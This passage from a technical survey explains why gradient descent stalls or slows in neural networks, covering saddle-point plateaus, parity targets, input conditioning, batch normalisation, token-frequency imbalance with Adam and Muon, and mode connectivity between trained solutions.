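To see whether neural networks behave the same way, Dauphin and colleagues searched for critical points of a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Critical points with higher error had a larger share of directions that curved downward. Many other directions had curvature close to zero, which is the condition for a plateau.

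Dauphin and colleagues also explained why Newton's method, a standard remedy, fails near a saddle. The method divides the gradient along each direction by the curvature in that direction, so it takes large steps where the surface is nearly flat. Where the curvature is negative, the division reverses the step and sends the weights towards the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues divided by the absolute value of the curvature instead, which keeps the step pointing downhill. Their method trained deep and recurrent networks better than the methods they compared it with.

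This work changed what researchers worried about, but it relied on random functions, like the spin-glass model, that involve no training data. It therefore can't explain why one data set produces a plateau and another doesn't.

### One pattern at a time

Linear networks show how data create plateaus, because Saxe and colleagues solved their training exactly. With whitened inputs and suitable starting weights, each input-output pattern in the data trains independently, like the two-weight network with a = 1 and b = s, where s is the pattern's strength (a singular value of the table of input-output correlations). If the two weights start equal and their product is p, then p grows at the rate 2p(s − p) under gradient flow. The number of steps it takes to go from p₀ to p₁ is therefore

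(1 / 2ηs) · ln[ p₁(s − p₀) / (p₀(s − p₁)) ]

Apart from the logarithm, the time is inversely proportional to s. Suppose a data set has two patterns with strengths 3 and 0.3, both products start at 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.01.

| Share of the pattern learned | Steps, strength 3 | Steps, strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 584 |
| 50% | 133 | 950 |
| 99% | 210 | 1,716 |

In the first 210 steps, the loss falls from 4.54 to 0.044. Over the next 290 steps it falls only to 0.040, because the network has already learned the strong pattern and has barely begun to learn the weak one. The weights are then close to a saddle point where the network fits the strong pattern perfectly but hasn't learned the weak one. The curvature there in the direction of the weak pattern is −0.3, the negative of that pattern's strength, so the weaker the remaining pattern, the longer the plateau.

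If both patterns had strength 3, the network would learn them together and the loss would fall once, with no second plateau. With many patterns of evenly graded strengths, the steps would merge into a smooth curve. A plateau in the middle of training therefore suggests a gap between the strengths of the patterns in the data.

Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with tanh units on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. The network learned the patterns in nearly the same order and at nearly the same times as the linear theory predicts. They warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

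The length of the initial plateau depends on the network's depth. With N layers of weights, the product p of the weights grows at the rate N·p^(2 − 2/N)·(s − p), where s is the strength of the pattern being learned. For a pattern of strength 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting product of 0.001, half of the learning takes about 350 steps with two layers and 910 with three. From a starting product of one millionth, it takes about 690 steps with two layers and 9,900 with three. The starting product therefore affects the plateau's length much more in deeper networks.

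Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that where training starts depends on the variance of the random initial weights. They set this variance to 1/w^γ, where w is the width of the layers, and let the width grow. Training then starts close to a saddle and far from any global minimum if γ is above 1, but very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle if γ is below 1.

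### Interchangeable hidden units

Nonlinear networks have another source of plateaus. Two hidden units in the same layer can swap all their weights without changing the network's function, and if they have the same incoming weights, one unit could replace both. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) studies the loss landscape around points where this happens.

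Suppose a network is at its best setting, and one hidden unit with output weight v is split into two copies with output weights αv and (1 − α)v. The gradient remains zero, as in the work of Safran and colleagues on extra units. This holds for every α, so a single critical point of the smaller network becomes a line of critical points of the larger one.

Whether these points are minima or saddles depends on the curvature in the directions that pull the two copies apart. That curvature is α(1 − α)v² times a matrix A, which is a sum over the training examples:

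A = v · Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ · φ″(u·xᵢ) · xᵢxᵢᵀ

Here ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output, φ″ is the second derivative of the activation function, and u is the unit's incoming weights, including any bias. If all the eigenvalues of A are positive, the points with α between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles. If they are all negative, the points with α between 0 and 1 are saddles and the rest are local minima. If the signs are mixed, every point on the line is a saddle. A depends on both the inputs and the remaining errors, so two data sets can give the same network different kinds of line.

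A line that contains both minima and saddles can stall training for a long time. The minima attract the weights, and since the loss is the same all along the line, the noise from training on single examples makes them wander along it at random. The weights escape only when they reach the part made of saddles.

Fukumizu and Amari simulated this by training a network with two inputs and three tanh units on 100 examples that a three-unit network had labelled. They started the weights near one of these local minima. The error stayed on a plateau until about the 50,000th pass through the data, then fell steeply. During the plateau, two of the units had nearly the same incoming weights, and the error fell when those weights separated.

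Architecture also affects this trap. If the network has several outputs, every point on the line is a saddle, so the line has no minima to attract the weights. Shortcut connections can also help, because they make hidden units distinguishable.

### Why MNIST seems to have no plateau

Plateaus seldom appear in modern practice, although researchers have reported them since the 1990s. They should be common if every network has interchangeable units. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, looked for the explanation in the inputs.

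They trained student networks with two hidden sigmoid units and one output to match a teacher network on three sets of inputs. Two were real datasets, Iris (four measurements per flower) and the MNIST digits. The third was artificial, with 60,000 inputs of 784 values each, drawn from a standard normal distribution. They ran 20 random starts on each set. Since the network and the kind of target were the same throughout, they attributed the differences between the learning curves to the statistics of the inputs.

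The theory covers very large input dimensions, where the weighted sum entering each hidden unit is close to Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the individual inputs. The training dynamics then depend only on overlaps such as Jᵢ·ΣJⱼ, where Jᵢ is the weight vector of student unit i and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and on similar overlaps with Σ², Σ³ and so on. If Σ has d different eigenvalues, Σᵈ and all higher powers are combinations of the lower ones. For given starting overlaps, the learning curve therefore depends on the inputs only through the eigenvalues of Σ.

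Yoshida and Okada solved the resulting equations numerically for a student and a teacher network, each with two erf units and all output weights fixed at 1. They defined a plateau as the period when the logarithm of the loss fell at less than half its final speed, and the plateau's height as the median loss over that period.

When all the eigenvalues had the same value μ, the plateau quickly became longer and lower as μ decreased. Its length grew faster than 1/μ, the factor by which a linear network would slow down. When half of the eigenvalues were raised and half lowered, keeping the mean at 1, the plateau became shorter as the gap between the two halves grew.

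The effect of μ comes from the shape of erf, which is nearly a straight line for small inputs. On the plateau, both student units roughly match the average of the two teacher units. If the units were exactly linear, this would be a perfect fit, so the remaining error comes only from the curved part of erf. For small μ, halving μ halves the loss at the start of training but divides the loss on the plateau by about eight. The force that separates the two student units also comes only from the curved part, so it shrinks much faster than μ does.

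This theory gives a reason why plateaus are easy to see on Iris and hard to see on MNIST. Yoshida and Okada put the mean eigenvalue at about 15.9 for Iris and 0.112 for MNIST. They suggest that training on MNIST may also have a plateau that is so long and low that nobody notices it. The artificial inputs have eigenvalues close to 1, so judging by scale alone, their plateau should be longer and lower than that of Iris.

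The comparison with real data has several weaknesses. The values 15.9 for Iris and 0.112 for MNIST match the mean squared input without the average subtracted, but the theory assumes inputs that average zero. Subtracting the averages lowers the Iris value to about 1.1, which is still well above MNIST's. Iris also has only four inputs, while the theory requires a large number. The scale also depends partly on units, since recording the flowers in metres instead of centimetres would divide every eigenvalue by 10,000.

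### Targets that give almost no signal

Some target functions stall training completely, no matter which network is used. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) showed this with parity functions in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Each input is d random bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of the bits contains an even number of ones and −1 otherwise. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is wide enough to compute any such function. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps dropped as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing.

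To see why, take the squared error ½(f(x) − h(x))², where f is the network and h the target. The gradient of the average loss with respect to weight j is

E[f·gⱼ] − E[h·gⱼ]

where gⱼ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight and E is the average over all inputs. Only the last term depends on which parity produced the labels.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Their product is itself the parity of the bits that belong to one subset and not to the other, and over uniformly random bits that product is 1 and −1 equally often. In geometric terms, the 2^d parities are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and E[h·gⱼ] is the component of gⱼ along one of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of all these components add up to at most E[gⱼ²]. Summing over the weights and averaging over the parities gives

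average of ‖E[h·g]‖² ≤ G² / 2^d

where G² is the average squared length of g, the list of all the gⱼ.

For 30 bits, 2^d is about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that identifies the target typically has length at most G/32,768. A random batch of n examples adds noise of about G/√n, so it takes about a billion examples per batch to bring the noise down to the size of that part. The rest of the gradient is the same for every parity, so following it can't lead to the right one.

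The bound holds for every architecture, and adding layers or units doesn't help unless it makes G enormous. It applies to a parity picked at random from the whole collection. Someone who knows the subset in advance can build a network for it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. The bound is also weaker for smaller collections. Only 4,060 parities use exactly three of 30 bits, and for these the limit on the typical signal is G/64.

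The examples contain enough information to learn parities. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent with small enough batches can learn them in a reasonable number of steps when it starts from specially built weights that don't depend on the target. The obstacle for ordinary training from random weights is therefore the averaged gradient.

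More informative labels can remove the plateau. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small pictures, each of a sloping line. The label was the product of k signs, one per line, with 1 for one direction of slope and −1 for the other. With only this label, training got much slower as k increased, until it made no progress. When they also supplied the sign for each picture, the same architecture learned far faster.

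### How long the search takes

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, used a single number, the information exponent, to measure the difficulty of targets between the easy and the hopeless. They considered problems in which training has to find one hidden direction in N dimensions, and the population loss depends only on m, the correlation between the current direction and the hidden one. A random start has m of about 1/√N, so training begins close to m = 0. The information exponent k is the lowest power of m, from 1 up, that has a non-zero coefficient when the loss is expanded around m = 0.

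Near the start, the slope of the loss is proportional to m^(k−1). With 1,000 dimensions, m is about 0.03, so the slope is of order 1 for k = 1, about 0.03 for k = 2 and about 0.001 for k = 3. Ben Arous and colleagues proved how many examples training needs if it uses each one once, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Information exponent | Examples needed | With N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 1,000 |
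| 2 | N·log N | 6,900 |
| 3 | N² | 1 million |
| 4 | N³ | 1 billion |

They also proved that training can't succeed with substantially fewer examples. When k is 2 or more, nearly all the examples are used on the plateau, in the search for a direction slightly better than random. The descent afterwards takes only on the order of N examples.

The exponent depends on the labels and the activation function together. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, z is the input's component along the hidden direction, and the label is z³. A student unit that cubes its own weighted sum has the population loss 15 − 9m − 6m³, so k = 1. If the student's activation function is z³ − 3z instead and the labels stay the same, the loss becomes 10.5 − 6m³ and k = 3, because the unit's output is now uncorrelated with the part of the label that is proportional to z. Giving the cubing student labels of z³ − 3z has the same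 effect. Ben Arous and colleagues report similarly large changes from small modifications of the activation function.

Most targets depend on more than one direction, and learning one part of a target can make the next part easier. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues described when this happens for functions of a few relevant bits. Each bit is 1 or −1, and the target is a sum of products of bits. The target meets the staircase condition if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit that isn't in the earlier products. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds, under the ordering that makes this number smallest.

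The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ is a staircase with a leap of 1, because each term adds one new bit. At the start, the label correlates with z₁, so the network learns z₁ quickly. Once the hidden units respond to z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives them a signal about z₂, and the network then learns z₃ in the same way. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ has a leap of 2, because after learning z₁ the network has to find two bits at once. The parity z₁z₂z₃ has a leap of 3, because the network has to find all three bits at once, so its loss curve should show one long plateau and then a sudden drop.

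### Changing the inputs instead of the target

Changing the distribution of the inputs can make the same parity learnable. The calculation for parities assumed that each bit is equally often 1 and −1. Suppose instead that the bits are still independent but each has average q. The label z₁z₂z₃ multiplied by z₁ equals z₂z₃, whose average is q². The label multiplied by an irrelevant bit z₄ has average q⁴. With q = 0, both averages are zero, so they don't distinguish relevant bits from irrelevant ones. With q = 0.5, which means that 75% of the bits are 1, the average is 0.25 for a relevant bit and about 0.06 for an irrelevant one, and gradient descent can use this difference from its first steps.

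Parities with many relevant bits need a stronger bias. With 15 relevant bits and q = 0.5, the averages are about 0.00006 and 0.00002. With q = 0.9, so that 95% of the bits are 1, they are 0.23 and 0.19. This is consistent with the theorem about vanishing gradients, which requires the candidate targets to be uncorrelated, because two parities that differ in j bits now have a correlation of q^j. The network must still learn how to combine the relevant bits, but the bias makes them easier to find among the others, which was very hard under the uniform distribution.

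### Saddles that flatten with depth

A change of architecture can lengthen or avoid a plateau while the data stay the same. Peyré (2026), in *Training (very) deep ResNets*, studies networks in which each of L layers adds a correction, scaled by 1/L, to its input. If each correction, before scaling, changes by at most K times as much as its input, the network stretches a small change in the input by a factor of at most (1 + K/L)^L, which never exceeds e^K. For L > K, it also shrinks the change to no less than (1 − K/L)^L times its original size. Signals therefore neither explode nor vanish as layers are added.

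Peyré warns that a loss with no bad local minima can still be hard to optimise. His example, which he credits to Raphaël Barboni, is exactly solvable and has no bad local minima, but its saddles become extremely flat as the depth grows. At depth eight, the surface has eight zero-loss minima around a saddle at −8.

One can reproduce these features with a network that only turns and stretches points in a plane. A complex number describes such an operation. Let every layer multiply its input by 1 + w/L, with the same complex weight w in all layers, so that the whole network multiplies by z = (1 + w/L)^L. Let the target b be a pure rotation, which has size 1. The loss is

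|(1 + w/L)^L − b|²

The gradient of the loss is zero only where z = b, which gives L minima with zero loss, and at w = −L, a saddle where the output is zero and the loss is 1. Halfway from this saddle to one of the minima, the loss is (1 − 2^(−L))², which is 0.56 with two layers and 0.992 with eight. With 32 layers it is less than a billionth below 1, so gradient descent started at this halfway point would hardly move.

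Whether training reaches this flat region depends on the target. Training starts at w = 0, where the corrections are zero and z = 1. Under gradient flow, z then moves in a straight line from 1 towards b, at a speed proportional to |z|^(2 − 2/L) times the remaining distance. The same exponent governs the growth of a pattern in a deep linear network.

If the target is a quarter turn, the line z follows stays at least 0.71 from zero, and there is no plateau. If the target is a half turn, b = −1, the line runs through zero and training heads into the saddle. With eight layers, the loss then falls from 4 to 1.008 in about 41 units of training time, and after 2,700 units it is still just above 1. For a turn of 170 degrees, z passes within 0.09 of zero, where the power of |z| is 0.09 for two layers but 0.014 for eight, so training gets through but takes longer in the deeper network.

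The shortcuts matter because they change where training starts. Without them, the same network would multiply by w^L, and a small initial w would put it close to the saddle. The shortcuts make it start at an output of 1, and training then leads back toward the saddle only for targets close to a half turn. Real networks have many weights and nonlinear layers, and Peyré notes that practical ResNets don't always scale their corrections by 1/L, so the numbers don't apply to them.

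## How do input statistics and architecture set the speed of gradient descent?

Training can be slow even on a loss surface with no saddles or bad minima. The loss surface of a linear model with squared error is a single bowl, and the inputs alone determine how long gradient descent takes to get close to the bottom.

### Conditioning in a linear model

As shown earlier, this model's Hessian is the average of x·xᵀ over the examples, regardless of the labels, so its entry for inputs j and k is the mean of xⱼ·xₖ.

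Suppose the model has 100 independent inputs, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and a very large number of examples. Each diagonal entry of the Hessian is the variance plus the squared mean, which is 2, and each off-diagonal entry is the product of two means, which is 1. If all the weights change by the same amount, the curvature is 2 + 99 = 101. If their changes add up to zero, the shared part cancels and the curvature is 1. There are 99 independent directions in which the changes add up to zero, so the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 101 and 99 eigenvalues of 1. Subtracting the mean from every input sets the off-diagonal entries to zero, and all 100 eigenvalues become 1. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990), in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, gave the general result that N inputs with mean m and variance v produce one eigenvalue of N·m² + v and N − 1 eigenvalues of v.

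With the uncentred inputs, the learning rate must stay below 2/101. At 1/101, one step eliminates the error in the steep direction, but the error in the other directions shrinks by only about 1% per step and takes 463 steps to fall 100-fold. With the centred inputs, a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. In general, the best fixed learning rate multiplies the remaining distance by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step, where κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. A 100-fold reduction therefore takes about 2.3·κ steps, or 233 for the uncentred inputs.

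Centring matters even more if the model has a bias. With uncentred inputs, raising all the weights slightly and lowering the bias to compensate hardly changes the outputs, so the surface is almost flat in that direction. The eigenvalues run from about 0.0098 to 102, so κ is about 10,400, whereas centring makes all the eigenvalues 1.

Centring the inputs leaves their correlations unchanged. Two centred inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, which might be neighbouring pixels, give a Hessian with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so κ is 19. Whitening the inputs to variance 1 removes the correlation and turns the Hessian into the identity matrix. In *Efficient Backprop*, Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) recommended centring the inputs and, better still, whitening them. They also judged most classical second-order methods, which use curvature to choose their steps, impractical for large networks.

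The number of examples affects the conditioning too. For centred, independent inputs with variance 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the spread of the eigenvalues, which narrows with more examples. With 100 inputs, κ is about 441 for 121 examples, 9 for 400 and 1.5 for 10,000. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla trained a linear unit with 100 inputs and found, as the law predicts, that training was slowest when there were about as many examples as inputs.

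### How layers pass on the imbalance

Each hidden layer takes the activations of the layer below as its input, so the same arithmetic applies. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1 and so have a positive mean, while tanh outputs can be centred on zero. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla used this difference to explain why tanh networks train faster. ReLU outputs also have a positive mean. If 1,000 independent ReLU units each receive a standard Gaussian signal, their outputs have mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, which gives eigenvalues of about 160 and 0.34 and a κ of about 470.

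The weights add an imbalance of their own. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, proved a bound for a linear network with first-layer weights V and second-layer weights W, and a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output:

κ(Gauss-Newton) ≤ κ(inputs) · (s_max(W)² + s_max(V)²) / (s_min(W)² + s_min(V)²)

Here κ(inputs) is the condition number of the inputs' second-moment matrix, and s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest factors by which a layer stretches a signal. κ is computed without zero eigenvalues. In deeper networks, the second factor becomes a weighted average that measures how unevenly the other layers stretch signals travelling to and from each layer. With whitened MNIST digits, standard random weights and a fixed width, κ grew roughly with the square of the depth. Widening the layers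 in proportion to the depth slowed or reversed this growth.

Good initial weights can prevent this extra imbalance. If all layers have the same width and start as pure rotations, every stretch factor is 1, and κ for the whole network equals κ for the inputs. Only the imbalance in the data then remains, though this may not last because training soon changes the weights. The overall scale of the weights also matters, since 50 layers that each shrink a signal by 10% pass on only 0.5% of it.

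Residual connections, or shortcuts, add a layer's input to its output, which turns a stretch factor s into s + 1. For five identical linear layers that stretch some directions by 1 and others by 0.1, with whitened inputs, κ is 0.1⁻⁸, or 100 million, without shortcuts and (2/1.1)⁸, or about 120, with them. This calculation assumes that the layers never reverse a direction. If a layer multiplies one direction by −0.9, adding a shortcut changes that factor to 0.1, which worsens the conditioning. The proof by Zhao and colleagues leaves out such cases, but they also measured κ at random starting weights on whitened MNIST and CIFAR-10, and shortcuts lowered it on both. This agrees with plots of the loss landscape, which look smoother for networks with shortcuts.

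These results are mostly for linear networks. In a leaky-ReLU network with one hidden layer, κ rose with width, the opposite of the linear case.

### Why batch normalisation speeds up training

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. For each hidden unit, it subtracts the mean over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result by two trained numbers. This centres the inputs of hidden layers much as one would centre pixels, but does not remove correlations between units. *Natural Neural Networks* (Desjardins, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) also removed these correlations by whitening each layer's activations, without changing the function that the network computes. Zhao and colleagues found that batch normalisation clearly lowered κ for a small linear network at its random starting weights, on unwhitened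 CIFAR-10 images.

Ioffe and Szegedy explained the benefit of batch normalisation as a reduction in "internal covariate shift", in which each layer has to keep adapting because its inputs change as the layers below it train. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by adding random noise after the normalisation layers of a VGG network, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The noisy network's layer inputs were less stable than those of a network without normalisation, yet it trained almost as fast as the normalised network without noise. This result makes the explanation hard to defend. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalisation smooths the loss surface. Early in training, the gradient changed close to 100 times less along the direction of a step in the normalised network than in the unnormalised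 one.

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, attributed most of batch normalisation's benefit to the larger learning rates it allows. Their 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in 165 passes through the data at an initial learning rate of 0.1. Without normalisation, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes. When they trained the normalised network at 0.0001, it was no more accurate than the unnormalised one.

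They also found why the unnormalised network could not take large steps. Before training, it predicted the same class for almost every image, so the gradients from different images pointed the same way. In its convolutional layers, the sum of the individual contributions to a gradient was about half as large as it would have been if they had all had the same sign. In the normalised network the contributions mostly cancelled, and the sum was 40 to 250 times smaller than that maximum. Similarly, the eigenvalue of 101 in the linear example comes from a component that all the examples share. Normalising only the last layer raised the usable learning rate to 0.03 and gave about two thirds of the gain in accuracy.

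These two accounts are compatible, since a smoother surface permits larger steps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that normalisation may also speed up training by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) addresses accuracy on new data rather than speed, and argues that normalisation limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. The experiments on speed mostly used CIFAR-10, so they provide little evidence about how the benefit depends on the data.

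### Frequent and rare tokens

The distribution of the labels can also slow training. Language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most frequent token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 100 most frequent make up about 45% of the text. The other 55% is spread over tokens that each make up less than 0.09%, so a model that learns only the frequent tokens still has a high average loss.

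In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model and tracked the loss separately for frequent and rare tokens. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens. Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient, made progress on tokens of all frequencies.

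To test whether class imbalance makes gradient descent slower than Adam, researchers recreated the imbalance in images. They kept the ten MNIST classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each, made by copying existing digits and drawing a small barcode in one corner. On ordinary MNIST, both methods drove the loss to zero. On the modified set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which were half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the two methods also performed similarly on a balanced subset, but Adam did better when the frequency of the kth most common class was proportional to 1/k.

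In a simplified loss, each class k has its own weight wₖ, and the loss is the sum of πₖ·wₖ²/2, where πₖ is the frequency of the class. The curvature along wₖ is then πₖ. If one class makes up 10% of the data and another 0.01%, the learning rate must stay below 20 for gradient descent to converge. At a rate of 10, gradient descent reduces the common class's error to zero in one step, but needs about 2,300 steps to reduce the rare class's error tenfold. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, which is also proportional to πₖ, so the frequency cancels.

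With cross-entropy loss, this imbalance in curvature develops during training. At the start, the output weights of every class have the same curvature. Once the model begins to recognise a class, the gradient and curvature for that class both become roughly proportional to its frequency, so the gradient's size can be used as a proxy for the curvature. For a simplified data set, Kunstner and colleagues proved that under gradient flow the loss on class k falls as 1/(πₖ·t), where πₖ is the class's frequency and t is time. Under sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

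The gap also appeared with full-batch training, so random batches did not cause it. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent, though this changes the objective. Imbalance alone doesn't always slow gradient descent. If all the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, gradient descent learns each independently and fits every class quickly. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

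In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) analysed how many steps it takes to train a linear model that predicts each token from the one before it, with squared error. The imbalance between common and rare tokens enters through the inputs, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are exactly the token frequencies. Under Zipf's law, the number of gradient descent steps needed for a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent it grows with the square root of vocabulary size, which they estimate means 100 times fewer steps at common vocabulary sizes. Experiments on web text with up to 32,000 tokens matched these predictions. When token frequencies fall off faster than 1/k, where k is the frequency rank, the number of gradient descent steps doesn't depend on vocabulary size and sign descent scales worse, so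 the better optimiser depends on the data.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats rare and frequent items more evenly still. It sets all the singular values of a layer's gradient matrix to the same size. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in the training data far more often than others. Every optimiser learned the frequently mentioned people, but Adam did better than stochastic gradient descent on the rare ones, and Muon did better than Adam. The standard version of Muon still uses Adam for the token embeddings and the output layer, where token imbalance enters most directly. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports that Muon learns frequent tokens faster too.

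### When an optimiser can remove the difficulty

Adam, Muon and related methods are preconditioned optimisers, which transform the gradient before taking a step. For a linear model, gradient descent on whitened inputs takes the same steps as gradient descent on the raw inputs with the gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian. Either transforming the data or changing the optimiser can therefore remove slow convergence caused by the input statistics for such a model.

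Rescaling each weight separately can remove an imbalance only if it lines up with individual weights. Token frequencies create this kind of imbalance, because each token has its own row of weights in the first and last layers. For the 100 uncentred inputs, every diagonal entry of the Hessian is 2, so dividing each weight's gradient by its own curvature leaves κ at 101. The two correlated pixels keep their κ of 19 for the same reason. Removing the imbalance in these last two cases requires a method that combines weights, or a change to the inputs.

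There is partial evidence on how much curvature imbalance remains under current optimisers. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of up to 150 million weights using the full Gauss-Newton matrix as a preconditioner. This cut training steps by a factor of 5.4 compared with Muon and with SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated set of directions. A version that ignored curvature between layers did nearly as well. Each step takes far more computation, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what methods that need less computation could gain.

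Methods that need less computation perform more similarly to one another. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that SOAP kept a slight lead over Muon for most of a large-batch training run. *Mousse* (2026) argues that Muon implicitly treats the loss surface as equally curved in every direction. Its method, which whitens the gradient before Muon's step, reached a lower validation loss than AdamW (a common variant of Adam), Muon and SOAP on models with 160 to 800 million weights.

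Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, measured the curvature along each optimiser's steps. In a model with 124 million weights, the two optimisers took steps of similar length, but the curvature along Adam's was 1.76 times as high on average. They then trained a smaller model on artificial text with progressively more uneven token frequencies. Relative to Muon's value on the least uneven text, the curvature along Adam's steps rose from 1.63 to 2.38, and along Muon's from 1.00 to 1.25. Adam's steps already had higher curvature before they added any imbalance, so the imbalance accounts for only part of the difference.

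Preconditioning cannot remove every difficulty. At a bad local minimum the gradient is zero, and multiplying it by any matrix leaves it zero. Changing the architecture can help in that case, as wider layers and shortcuts do in some of the teacher-student problems. For the parity functions, the part of the gradient that identifies the target is too small to detect among the sampling noise, and rescaling the gradient enlarges the noise along with the signal.

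An optimiser also cannot supply examples that the data set lacks. If tokens were drawn independently from a vocabulary of 30,000 that follows Zipf's law, the two rarest would appear side by side, in a given order, about once in 100 billion pairs. Kunstner and colleagues caution that faster progress on the training loss of rare classes may partly be overfitting, though the validation loss showed a similar pattern in their GPT-2 run.

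## How large are the regions of good solutions, and are they connected?

Two training runs that start from different random weights almost never end at the same weights, even if both fit the data perfectly. Whether a path of constant loss connects two such solutions can depend on the labels, as the two-weight network f(x) = w₁·w₂·x shows. On data set A, its solutions form the two branches of the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 1. The loss stays constant along a branch, for example from (2, ½) to (½, 2), but every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses an axis, where the product of the weights is zero and the loss is ½. On data set B, which differs only in its labels, the solutions are the two axes, which meet at the origin, so every solution connects to every other.

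The architecture matters as well, because adding a second hidden unit joins the two branches. The network is then f(x) = (w₁·w₂ + w₃·w₄)·x. If training on data set A has reached w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₃ = w₄ = 0, the weights can move to w₁ = w₂ = −1 and w₃ = w₄ = 0 by following w₁ = w₂ = cos θ and w₃ = w₄ = sin θ as θ goes from 0 to 180 degrees. The sum in brackets is cos²θ + sin²θ, which is always 1, so the loss stays at zero along the whole path.

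### Barriers and curved paths

The usual measure of separation is the loss barrier. For two solutions w_A and w_B with about the same loss, it is

max over t of L((1 − t)·w_A + t·w_B) − ½·(L(w_A) + L(w_B))

with t running from 0 to 1. Some studies use the error rate instead of the loss. When the barrier is close to zero, the two solutions are linearly connected. Between (2, ½) and (½, 2) it is 0.16, so they are connected, but not linearly.

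Researchers look for a curved path by fixing the two endpoints and training the curve between them. A quadratic path has one adjustable point, w_M, and follows (1 − t)²·w_A + 2t(1 − t)·w_M + t²·w_B. With w_M at (0.75, 0.75), the loss along the path from (2, ½) to (½, 2) never rises above about 0.0001.

Two groups found that such paths exist between solutions of large networks trained from different random starts. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used simple curves, such as a chain of straight segments. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, searched for minimum energy paths, which chemists use to describe the easiest way for a molecule to change shape. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the paths they found were essentially flat in both training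 and test loss. This property is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a well-trained solution. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later showed that the paths belong to low-loss regions of several dimensions, each of which connects many independently trained networks.

Some reported connections are between solutions that were not trained independently. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that the two ResNet-50 networks Garipov and colleagues connected on ImageNet both came from the same pretrained model.

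Solutions also aren't always connected. Nguyen's theorem shows that in wide networks all the solutions lie in one valley, but *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that at small widths the zero-loss set can split into separate pieces, as it does in the two-weight network. It also proves that different optimisers can end up in different pieces with a loss barrier between them.

### Straight lines after a shared start

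In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when two trained networks are connected by a straight line in weight space with no error barrier, meaning no rise in error along the way. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of examples and different random image distortions. Small fully connected networks ended up linearly connected even when the copies separated at the very start. Larger image networks did so only if the copies had first trained together for a while, usually a small fraction of the total steps according to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023). The region where training ends therefore seems to be determined early.

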